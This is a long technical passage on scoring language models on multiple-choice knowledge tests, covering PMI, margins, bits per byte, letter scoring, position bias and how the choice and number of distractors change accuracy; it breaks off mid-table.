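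Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove the competition altogether, using COPA, which tests causes and effects rather than factual knowledge but has sentences that are easy to reverse. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first ending the higher probability, although bars usually close because of the hour. In the reversed version, the tester puts each option first ("It was 3 AM so") and scores the same text, "the bar closed", after it. Different wordings of an answer then can't compete for probability, and the model got the item right. Small changes of wording also stopped mattering. Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" lowered the original score from about -16 to -20, while the reversed score stayed at about -12.

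Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why plain probability does worse than PMI, but their results for the whole dataset support this only weakly. Reversing the sentences raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas PMI on the original sentences reached 89.2%. The reversed sentences are less natural, as Holtzman and colleagues say, and this may have hidden a benefit. Competition clearly determines the answer chosen on some items, but it's uncertain how much it lowers accuracy overall.

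### Common strings and what PMI corrects

"Canada" scored higher than "U.S. of A." partly because it is much more common in text. Generic replies such as "I don't know" benefit in the same way. PMI removes this advantage by subtracting the answer's log probability after a neutral prompt, which is also high for common answers.

The choice of neutral prompt matters. Holtzman and colleagues found that probabilities with no context at all varied wildly, so they used the end of the question instead, for instance "because" for COPA and "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. They tested the rules on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3, PMI was the best or joint best on 62.5% of them, and the mean came next with 18.75%. The averages hide large differences, however. These are the accuracies of that model on five of the sets, with the chance level and the result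 of ignoring the question and picking the most probable answer after the neutral prompt:

| Dataset | Chance | Neutral prompt only | Sum | Mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
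| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The neutral-prompt column goes a long way towards explaining the last one. In OpenBookQA the commonest string is right only 10.6% of the time, far below chance, so removing the effect of frequency adds almost 25 points. In ARC-Easy the commonest string is right more often than chance, and the same subtraction costs 10 points. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers there. (The pattern isn't universal. On COPA, common endings were right slightly more often than chance and PMI still helped.)

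This gives a tester of factual knowledge a reason to prefer one scoring rule over another before seeing any scores. There is a good case for subtracting the effect of a name's fame in a balanced set like BEAR, where fame is no evidence that the name is right. In a lopsided set fame is evidence, though the tester may not want to reward a model for relying on it.

PMI can also overcorrect. By Bayes' rule, it ranks the answers by how probable each one makes the question:

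$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \log \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the questions now compete for each answer. If the model treats a name as the answer to many questions, each question gets a smaller share of the probability. The model divides the probability among more than 50 countries for "Africa" but only 12 for "South America", which puts "Africa" at a disadvantage even when it is correct.

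Wiegreffe and colleagues tested PMI on three datasets and six models from 2022 or earlier. It always raised accuracy when the model didn't see the options. It usually lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which had both been further trained to follow instructions. They recommend PMI or a similar correction for models trained only to predict the next token, and no correction for instruction-trained models that see a lettered list.

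### The margin

The margin records the size of the gold answer's lead, which accuracy ignores. For a gold answer g and a distractor d it is

$$m = S(g) - S(d)$$

With summed log-probabilities, the exponential of the margin is the ratio of the two probabilities. Kampala's lead of 0.9 over Bandar Seri Begawan in BEAR's example means that the model assigned the true statement about 2.5 times the probability. If a model's margin on an item improves from -3 to -0.5, its accuracy doesn't change because it still gets the item wrong, but the margin shows that most of the gap has closed.

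*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* used the margin to check that a set of facts was new to a model before teaching them. QLoRA is a cheap way of training a model further by adjusting a small number of added weights. The facts came from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and concerned 14 small cities, for example which road is nearest to a given school. The researchers replaced every name with a code such as "POI-TRAIN-000001", so that the model, Qwen3-4B, couldn't draw on what it had read about the places. They then compared each gold answer with five distractors, taken from the gold answers to other questions and of the same type where possible, and scored all of them by the mean per token. The results before any training were:

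| Questions | Names | Exact answers | Pairs won by gold answer | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | real | 8.1% | 71.2% | 3.87 |
| Training | codes | 2.4% | 58.5% | 0.26 |
| Reworded | real | 15.7% | 69.0% | 4.02 |
| Reworded | codes | 9.9% | 59.3% | 0.84 |

With real names, a margin of 3.87 means that the gold answer's tokens were typically about 48 times as probable as the distractor's. With codes, they were only 1.3 times as probable. The share of pairs in which the gold answer scores higher also falls towards its chance level of 50%, but much less sharply. The study attributes the small remaining advantage to patterns in the structure of the data and the types of answer. One trained version later answered about 95% of the reworded questions exactly. Since the model had almost no preference for the right answers before training, this success must come mostly from the training.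 The study gives margins only for the untrained model, but a tester could track the margin during training to see which facts the model is starting to learn.

A mean margin can mislead. In the rows with codes, it is three times as large for the reworded questions as for the training questions, while the share of pairs won hardly differs. A few very wide leads could produce this difference. Averaging over distractors can also hide a wrong answer. If the gold answer scores -2 and five distractors score -1.5, -6, -7, -8 and -9, the mean margin is 4.3 and the gold answer wins four of the five pairs, yet the model gets the item wrong. The smallest margin, here -0.5, is worth reporting alongside the mean because it decides the forced choice.

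Margins also include any effect the scoring rule fails to remove, such as that of a rare spelling. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' probabilities for wrong options with how often students had picked them. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.18 when scoring the answer text and between 0.28 and 0.37 when scoring the option letters. One likely reason for the lower correlation with answer text is that a text's probability depends on its wording as well as its plausibility as an answer.

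### What evaluation standards recommend

The choice of rule matters more because testers don't all use the same one. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, published answer-text scores on ARC-Challenge for Falcon-7B, a model from 2023, range from 42.4% to 49.7%. The testers used different rules and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and didn't always report these details.

Gu and colleagues compared the sum, the mean per token, the mean per character and PMI on ten datasets with 15 models to choose a rule for each dataset. They recommend PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unexpected words. They recommend the mean per character for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU and two others, and the sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande. The choice of rule makes no difference for WinoGrande because the scored text is the same for every option, as in the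 reversed version of COPA.

OLMES chose a scoring rule for each dataset mainly by accuracy, with exceptions to save computation or on principle. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and the mean per character for seven. OLMES chose the mean per character because it takes less computation, and it scored an average of 0.4 points below the best rule for each model. On BoolQ, OLMES rejected a rule that accidentally favored "yes". Choosing by accuracy is therefore a flawed method, because the most accurate rule is not always the one that measures knowledge best. But fixing one rule per dataset prevents a developer from trying all four and publishing the most flattering result.

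Even an agreed scoring rule can't be applied to models whose log-probabilities are unavailable. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by mean log-probability per token and had closed models write the number of the chosen option. They report 90.6% for GPT-5 and 89.4% for the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. The 1.2-point gap is too small to interpret when the two models were tested differently.

The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the work on OLMES took place, has since built a larger suite of 43 tasks, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. It relies mostly on lettered lists for large models and keeps answer-text scoring for a few tasks such as HellaSwag. Small models, with up to about a billion parameters, often score no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so accuracy can't show whether a change in their training helped. For these the suite measures bits per byte, which uses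 the gold answer alone:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(g \mid q)}{\text{bytes in } g}$$

A lower value is better. "Kampala" is seven bytes long, so a probability of 1/128, which is seven bits, gives 1 bit per byte. This measure was still in use in September 2026. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports it for the answers to ARC and MMLU, and leaves a multiple-choice test out of its main table unless at least one model scores five points above chance.

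Bits per byte can improve long before accuracy does, but it is computed on the gold answer alone. A model that learns to write in the style of exam answers will lower its bits per byte even if the log-probability of the distractors rises just as much. The margin between the gold answer and the distractors is the better measure of factual knowledge because an increase they share cancels out.

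## Scoring answer letters, and why the order of options is shuffled

In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, a list such as "A. Thimphu", "B. Kampala", "C. Buenos Aires" and "D. Bandar Seri Begawan", and then the word "Answer:". The letter with the highest logit is the model's choice, so each question takes only one run of the model. Each letter is a single token, so the tester doesn't have to choose between the sum, the mean and PMI. The letters also receive much more of the probability than answer texts that the prompt doesn't show, which may hold only a few per cent. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found that two small Qwen3 models put 79% and 73% of their probability on the letters A to D.

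Scoring answer letters requires the model to know that the capital of Uganda is Kampala and also to connect Kampala with the letter B, a step that researchers call symbol binding. A model that knows the capital but can't do the binding will score at chance. Gu and colleagues found that small models often can't use the lettered format at all, and recommend scoring the answer text for these models instead.

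### Adding up "A" and "a"

A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same letter, including "A", "a" and versions with a space in front. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used letter scoring to check what models still knew after training meant to make them forget dangerous material. The top answer often changed when they combined these variants. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.40, "A" has 0.35, "a" has 0.15 and "b" has 0.02. The most probable single token is "B", but adding the variants gives option A 0.50 and option B 0.42.

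As with several names for one answer, the tester should add the probabilities of the variants, not their logits. In terms of logits, the score of the first option is

$$s(\text{A}) = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{A}}} + e^{z_{\text{a}}}\right)$$

Adding logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so one very improbable variant can give an option a low score even if another variant is probable. If "A" has probability 0.60 and "a" has 0.0001, while "B" has 0.10 and "b" has 0.01, adding the probabilities puts the first option ahead, 0.60 to 0.11. Multiplying them puts the second ahead, 0.001 to 0.00006. Easley and Farquhar write that they sum logits, though their example adds probabilities. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for detecting false statements about images, uses the correct formula to pool five spellings of "True".

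Pooling can inflate the score for A relative to B, because "a" is also an English word. After "Answer:", some of the probability of "a" may belong to replies such as "a city in Uganda". A tester can check for this by looking at how much each variant contributes to the pooled score.

### A model that likes the first option

Letters and positions can attract a model whatever they stand for. Take a model that gives the gold answer a logit 1 higher than each of three distractors because of its content, and adds 2 to whichever option is in position A. The tester shows the question in four cyclic orders, moving every option along one place each time, with the last going to the front:

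| Gold answer in | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | gold answer |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | distractor in A |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | distractor in A |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | distractor in A |

The model answers A every time, so it is right in one order out of four. Its accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing, although it favours the gold answer's content in every order.

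Averaging each option's logits over the four orders recovers that preference. The gold answer gets (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and each distractor gets (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. In general, if an option's logit is a content score c plus a position bonus b, then over k cyclic orders

$$\bar{z}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(c_a + b_j\right) = c_a + \bar{b}$$

Each option appears in each position once, so all four get the same average bonus, which cancels and leaves the gold answer's lead of 1. Averaging logits is safe here because the normaliser within each order is the same for all four letters. Averaging probabilities also works in this case, giving the gold answer 0.39 and each distractor 0.20. A majority vote would produce a four-way tie, because each option wins exactly one order.

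Khan and colleagues found a real question that fits this pattern almost exactly. They were studying quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. The question asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the gold answer is "flashlights and extra batteries". Qwen3-0.6B chose that answer in all four orders of the options. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, the model answered A every time and so was right only once, but the gold answer still had the highest average probability, 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up. The researchers selected this question using a rule designed to find such cases, so it isn't typical. Over 1,200 questions, averaging the probabilities across four orders raised accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% for the 4-bit model and from 49.4% to 54.8% for the original.

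Averaging over cyclic orders doesn't cancel every effect of option order, because the options stay in the same sequence and each one nearly always follows the same neighbour. When Khan and colleagues repeated the averaging with the list reversed, the chosen answer differed on 19% of questions for the original 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 15% for one with 1.7 billion. Using all possible orders would balance the neighbours too, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than three million. Even the cyclic orders take one run per option, so a list of a hundred options would need a hundred runs.

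### What one random shuffle does

Most testers shuffle each question's options once and run the question once. Shuffling keeps an uneven answer key from raising or lowering the score of a model biased toward one letter. If the gold answer always came first, the model in the example would score 100%, and a similar model with its bonus on D would score 0%. After a random shuffle, both score about 25%.

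Shuffling the options spreads the position bias over the questions but doesn't remove it. A model that always answers A still does so, and its 25% on four-option questions looks just like the score of a model that guesses at random. Adding questions doesn't help, because position determines the model's answer to every one. To remove the bias, the tester has to show each question in several orders and combine the scores, or estimate the bonus that each position gets and subtract it.

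In a small test, random shuffling also leaves the gold answer under some letters more often than others. A tester can avoid this by assigning the gold answer to each letter equally often, and can use the same option orders for every model.

### Is it the letter or the place?

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models and made the effect widely known. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct answer moved to D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% with the original order and 65.3% with the correct answers at A, so moving them to A put the weaker model ahead. Randomly shuffling the options did not noticeably change the models' preferences.

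In an ordinary list, the first option is always labelled A. To separate the effects of letter and position, Zheng and colleagues first scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and then removed them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across questions grouped by the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual list, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of this model's bias came from the letters. Some other models still had a pronounced preference for certain positions without letters.

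Their remedy, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for each letter from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, with the options shown in all cyclic orders. It then divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by that preference, so those questions need only one run each. In the worked example, this subtracts 2 from the logit of A, and the gold answer then has the highest score in every order.

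Real models respond less neatly. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and split the bias into two parts. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the cyclic orders. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A question on which the model sticks to one option contributes one answer to each letter, so it can't make the totals uneven. Over all questions, therefore,

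$$\text{standard deviation of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The model in the worked example has a flip rate of 1 and a skew of 0.43, the highest possible with four options.

PriDe mainly lowered the skew. On average, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the gold answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but the flip rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by only half a point. Another method shows each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option. It narrowed the gap to 8.2 points, lowered the flip rate by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order also rose, by 6.2 points, so some of the added consistency was in wrong answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, likewise found a prompting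 method that made a GPT model less sensitive to order without significantly changing its accuracy. Both groups recommend reporting order sensitivity alongside accuracy.

### Ninety-five per cent on random words

Many testers put a few solved examples in the prompt, and these can give the answer away as well. In *ABCD*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) measured this with a test called NonsenseQA. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of 5 to 20 random words, with four options of one to six random words each. The researchers marked one option as correct at random. Nothing in a question indicates which option was marked, so accuracy should be 25%. Of 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, several had a median accuracy above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

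When the researchers put the correct answer at A in the test questions, they also put it at A in the five solved examples that came before, so a model could score well by repeating the letter from the examples. The reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred explicitly to the earlier answers. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but consistently scored above 50%, and Gemma-3-27B scored high only some of the time.

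These scores show that shuffling the answer options in the test questions is not enough. The tester also has to shuffle the options in the examples, and independently, so that the examples' answer letters carry no information about the test question. The scores don't show that published results are inflated by 70 points, because few real tests would use five examples with the same answer letter.

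Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the model write out the full text of its choice. A small text-similarity model then matches that text to the options. On NonsenseQA this brought several models close to 25%, while some stayed at around 50%. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy across positions of the gold answer fell on average to a third of its original value, but on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average variance barely changed.

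### The same questions scored both ways

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared letter scoring with answer-text scoring. They gave identical questions to eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each at its usual 16-bit precision and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. One question set, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with an invented one, and its published version always lists the correct answer first.

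The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% on HaluEval in the published order and 0.5% with the options reversed, because it chose the first option almost every time. Its answer-text score was 47.6%, close to chance (50%). TinyLlama-1.1B tended to choose the second option, scoring 18.8% in the published order and 80.2% in reverse. Averaged over models and datasets, reversing the list left the 16-bit models' choice unchanged only 45% of the time.

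On the school science questions of ARC-Easy, four of the eight models scored higher with letters than with answer text, while three fell to chance. The lettered format may help a model that can match answers to letters, because the prompt lists all the options. If a model can't do this, its score mostly reflects the position of the correct answer.

The main subject of the study was how quantization changes accuracy, and there the scoring rule could decide the conclusion. These are the changes for SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 HaluEval questions when its weights went from 16 to 4 bits:

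| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer text, mean per token | +9.8 |
| Answer text, sum | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letters, published order | -13.6 |
| Letters, average of both orders | -7.3 |

Quantization can alter a model's preference for a position as well as its knowledge, so one tester could report that it made the model better at recognising correct answers, and another that it made the model much worse. In all eight models, the 4-bit version differed significantly from the original in how often it chose the first-listed option, with five choosing it more often and three less often. If the correct answer always comes first, any such shift looks like a change in knowledge.

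Abbas and colleagues then compared 64 such changes, across eight models, two levels of compression and four sets of questions. The changes measured by letter scoring and by answer-text scoring had a correlation of 0.10. Noise alone would keep this correlation below 1, so the researchers estimated its ceiling by splitting the questions into random halves and checking how well each method agreed with itself. The reliabilities were 0.84 for letters and 0.70 for answer text, and the square root of their product gives a ceiling of about 0.77. The two methods therefore disagree far more than noise can explain. By contrast, the mean and the sum, two rules for scoring the same answer text, had a correlation of 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.62.

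Position preference explains only part of the difference between letter scoring and answer-text scoring. When Abbas and colleagues averaged the letter scores over all cyclic orders of the options, the correlation between the two methods rose only to 0.13. The remaining difference could come from symbol binding, from seeing the other options or from the wording of the answers, and the study doesn't separate these. The correlation also concerns changes in accuracy, most of which were close to zero, so it doesn't show that the two methods would rank different models in unrelated orders.

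For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the answer text under more than one rule and trusting an effect only if the rules agree. They also advise saving the raw score of every option, since a later tester can't rescore the test from the chosen letters alone. They tested only one lettered template and no model above two billion parameters.

### Do large models still do it?

Large models show the effect much less on questions they can answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving every gold answer in MMLU to one letter, with the models writing their choice. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in points:

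| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The jump to 56.9 points for the smallest model fits the NonsenseQA result, since the examples in a prompt can add their own bias. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for most models, but letter scoring reads the logits straight after the question, so the model cannot reason first. The gaps were often larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's reached 20.8 points in Chinese even with reasoning.

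*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score (2026)* reports that shuffling the options of law school admission questions did not significantly change accuracy for large or small models. This is weak evidence by itself that order has little effect on a model's choices, because the model in the worked example would also keep its 25% accuracy from one random order to the next while changing its choice on three questions out of four. The share of changed answers is more informative, and in this paper it was 0.5% to 6.2% for the leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones.

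Some of those changes may be unrelated to order, because a commercial model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Ok and colleagues checked this on MMLU with three OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when asked again in the same order and 1.6% in a different order. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%. Reordering had a clear effect of its own only for GPT-6 Luna, which changed 16.8% and 21.0%. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, also reports that the score of xAI's Grok 4 on one small dataset varied more with the order of the options than with repetition.

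A strong preference can remain hidden as long as the model knows the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. The model picked the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7%, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct answer was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. This fits the worked example, where the bonus decides the answer only if it exceeds the lead from content. Ok and colleagues found the same pattern in open models, whose answers changed with the order mainly on questions where the two leading options were close in probability. In a test of factual knowledge, those questions are likely to be the ones about obscure facts, so a small order effect on a general exam doesn't guarantee a small one there.

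## How the choice and number of distractors change the score

Shuffling controls for the order of the options, but not for which wrong answers are included. Suppose a model scores "Sydney" above "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" above every other city. If the options are Canberra, Thimphu, Kampala and Buenos Aires, the model gets the item right. If Sydney replaces any of the three wrong options, the model gets the item wrong with the same scores.

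The score also depends on the pool from which the distractors are drawn. If the pool holds only capitals, Sydney isn't in it, and the model would pass even against every other capital in the world. A pool of all cities contains Sydney, but a random draw of three will nearly always miss it.

### The chance of drawing a rival

With answer-text scoring, this chance is easy to calculate, because the model scores each answer separately and a new distractor leaves the other scores unchanged. Let the pool hold N false candidates, of which r score above the gold answer. Call these r the rivals. The tester draws m distractors at random, and the model gets the item right if none of them is a rival. Out of all the possible draws, the share that avoids every rival is

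$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{\binom{N-r}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}} \approx \left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^m$$

The approximation treats the draws as independent, which is accurate as long as m is small compared with N.

With one distractor, the model passes with probability 1 − r/N. For a question with one true answer and one wording, this probability equals K, the share of false answers that the gold answer beats. If the tester uses the whole pool, the model passes only when r is zero, which is the criterion for K*. Accuracy therefore moves from K to K* as the tester adds distractors.

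If a pool of 1,000 false candidates contains 20 rivals, the gold answer ranks 21st. The model then passes about 94% of the time with 3 random distractors, 83% with 9 and 12% with 99. (The approximation gives 13.5% with 99.) Only one candidate in 50 is a rival, so a small random set usually contains none. The usual four-option test would therefore make this model look nearly perfect on a fact for which it scores 20 wrong answers above the right one.

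### Two models that change places

A harder test can reverse the order of models' scores, which is a bigger problem than lowering them all in step. Suppose model A has 20 rivals (wrong answers it scores above the correct one) for every fact. Model B has no rivals for half the facts and 500 for the other half, where the correct answer ranks in the middle of the pool.

| Distractors drawn | Model A | Model B |
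|---|---|---|
| 1 (average K) | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% |
| 9 | 83% | 50% |
| 99 | 12% | 50% |
| all 1,000 (average K*) | 0% | 50% |

Model A scores much higher than model B with 3 distractors and much lower with 99. The order switches at 34. With few distractors, the chance of failing a fact is roughly m times r/N, so the score depends on the average number of rivals, and the facts for which model B has 500 rivals lower its score a lot. With many distractors, a fact adds to the score only if it has almost no rivals, and it no longer matters whether a failed fact has 20 or 500. Model A is better for narrowing down the possibilities and model B for getting an answer, so which model knows more depends on the use.

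People who test recommender systems ran into the same problem. A recommender ranks a catalogue of items, such as films, for each user. A common test hides a film the user watched and checks how high the recommender ranks it. Ranking a whole catalogue is slow, so many researchers ranked the hidden film against a small random sample instead. Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that this shortcut can put recommenders in the wrong order.

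In one example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items in five cases. Recommender A always ranks the hidden item 100th. Recommender C ranks it 2nd once and between 212th and 5,342nd in the other four cases. When scored by the average of one divided by the rank, C gets 0.101, while A and the third recommender, B, both get 0.010. When the hidden item is ranked against only 99 random items, the same measure gives A 0.630, B 0.336 and C 0.325, so C drops from first to last. Repeating the random draw doesn't correct this, because the error is systematic. In an experiment with real film ratings, the sampled test would also have picked the worst recommender as the best.

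AUC was the only one of Krichene and Rendle's measures that the sample size did not affect. It is the share of other items that the hidden item outranks, so it is the counterpart of K. Krichene and Rendle advise testers to avoid sampling where they can and otherwise to scale the sampled rank up to the full catalogue. For example, if 5 of 99 sampled items outrank the hidden one, its estimated rank among 10,000 is about 506. This simple correction does not change forced-choice accuracy, because a gold answer that outranks every sampled distractor keeps an estimated rank of 1.

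Sampling is hard to avoid, though. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) points out that real catalogues easily reach tens of millions of items, and the pools for factual questions can be just as large. A tester who has to sample can at least get several tests out of one large draw. If j of M random distractors beat the gold answer, the expected result with a smaller number m is

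$$\frac{\binom{M-j}{m}}{\binom{M}{m}}$$

Scores for 99 distractors can also be used to calculate the accuracy with 3 or 9, without running the model again. They aren't enough to calculate the accuracy with 1,000, because a distractor outside the sample may score higher than the gold answer even when none of the 99 does.

### Choosing distractors that a model might prefer

Random draws mostly miss the rivals, so a tester can search for them instead. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared several methods for doing this on a January 2021 copy of Wikidata with 10 million entities. The table shows the first three distractors that each method found for the president of the USA, when the gold answer was Donald Trump. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, produced the model-chosen distractors.

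| Method | First three distractors |
|---|---|
| Random | Hugo Heermann, Suzanna von Nathusius, Bernhard Heinrich Overberg |
| Semantic | Barron Trump, Donald Trump Jr., Ivanka Trump |
| Temporal, then semantic | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, Bill Clinton |
| Model-chosen | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, John F. Kennedy |

The random method takes any entity of the right type, which here means any person. The semantic method describes each entity by its facts in the database, gives more weight to rare features and picks the entities most similar to the gold answer. For Trump, this brings up his family. The temporal method starts with answers that used to be true and fills the remaining places with semantic distractors. In the model-chosen method, a search looks for the continuations that the tested model finds most probable, while a filter allows only names from the pool. (Even so, the model's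 top fifteen included Kim Jong-un and the swimmer Michael Phelps.)

The researchers first tried these methods on Pythia-6.9B with 1,000 facts. A fact counted as known only if the gold answer outscored every distractor. The first model-chosen distractor outscored the gold answer 60% of the time. As more were added, up to 100, the share of known facts levelled off at 35%.

The fall from 40% with one distractor to 35% must come from the search being approximate. An exact search would pick the highest-scoring false candidate as the first distractor, and a gold answer that outscores that candidate outscores the whole pool. Model-chosen distractors therefore bring the score close to K* after a few comparisons, whereas random distractors do so only when the sample is nearly as large as the pool.

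Temporal distractors were hard but rarely available. Only about 1% of the facts in Wikidata had one, so on the main sample the temporal method did no better than the semantic one. The researchers then collected 1,000 facts with at least one former answer. With a single distractor per fact, the share of known facts was 17 points lower for the temporal method than for the semantic one. But temporal distractors partly test how current a model's knowledge is, since a model that picks Obama over Trump may have learned the fact correctly from older text.

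A distractor that resembles the gold answer isn't always harder to reject. Barron Trump resembles his father in the database, but few texts would lead a model to call him president. *MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of similarity in a reasoning task based on Mastermind, a game of deducing a hidden colour code. It offered the right code beside either random codes or near misses, which differed from the right code in one place, and ranked the options by log-likelihood. In the largest game, all eight models scored lower with near misses than with random codes. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 72% to 61%. In the smallest game, no model scored lower with near misses, and most scored slightly higher.

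### Do harder distractors measure knowledge better?

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, so Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the methods with human judgements of what GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, knew about 210 facts. One group of people put each question to the model in their own words until it gave an answer of the right type, and a second group marked the answers. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the facts in the same order and about 0 when the measures are unrelated.

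| Measure | Correlation with human judgement | Distractors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.225 | about 130 |
| Temporal, then semantic | 0.242 | about 110 |
| Model-chosen distractors | 0.282 | about 15 |
| Probability of the gold answer | 0.262 | none |
| Larger model as judge | 0.293 | none |

The last column gives the number of distractors at which the correlation peaked for the first two methods, and at which it came close to its best value for model-chosen distractors. Harder distractors do better and need much less computation, but all these correlations are weak, and the differences between the methods are small for a sample of 210 facts. The probability of the gold answer, without distractors, matched the human judgements better than scores using random or temporal distractors did. The judgements were also noisy, since the people who marked the answers agreed only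 moderately.

The study's stronger argument for distractors comes from badly worded questions. Templates often produce errors such as "Tokyo is located in the Japan". The researchers corrected 32 flawed sentences and measured how well each method preserved the order of the facts. Kendall's τ between the original and corrected versions was 0.92 with model-chosen distractors and 0.63 with the probability of the gold answer. Awkward wording affects all the options, so it probably changes the gold answer's probability much more than its rank among them.

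### From four options to a hundred

The effect of adding distractors is harder to calculate when the model is scored on answer letters or writes out its choice, because the prompt then includes the other options. A longer list can add more wrong answers that compete with the correct one, and its length alone can make it harder for the model to process.

In most experiments, accuracy falls as the number of options grows. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from textbook statements, some of which a model has altered to make them false. Each option lists a combination of statements, and the task is to find the combination in which all are true. Going from 4 options to 10 lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.1% to 44.9%, of Qwen3-32B from 49.7% to 29.5% and of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.6% to 15.0%. The three models ranked in the same order with 4 options as with 10.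 The order also held across five sets of questions drawn with different random seeds, although the gaps between the models were wide enough to make a reversal unlikely.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found an exception. On 300 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and the Llama models did about equally well with 5 and with 11 options. On bAbI, a set of questions about short, simple stories, the number of options made a significant difference for every model tested. The sampling formula may explain the mathematics result. If a model works out the answer before looking for it in the list, the answer has no rivals, so r is zero and extra distractors don't lower the score.

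*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) reports the most extreme test so far. It tests spelling by asking models for the number of the one misspelt sentence in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences. The researchers wrote 30 misspelt sentences and used the same ones at every list length from 4 to 100. For each misspelt sentence at each length, they drew 1,000 sets of distractors and shuffled the order every time. The easy setting draws distractors only from simpler sentences, while the full setting draws them from all the correct sentences.

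| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
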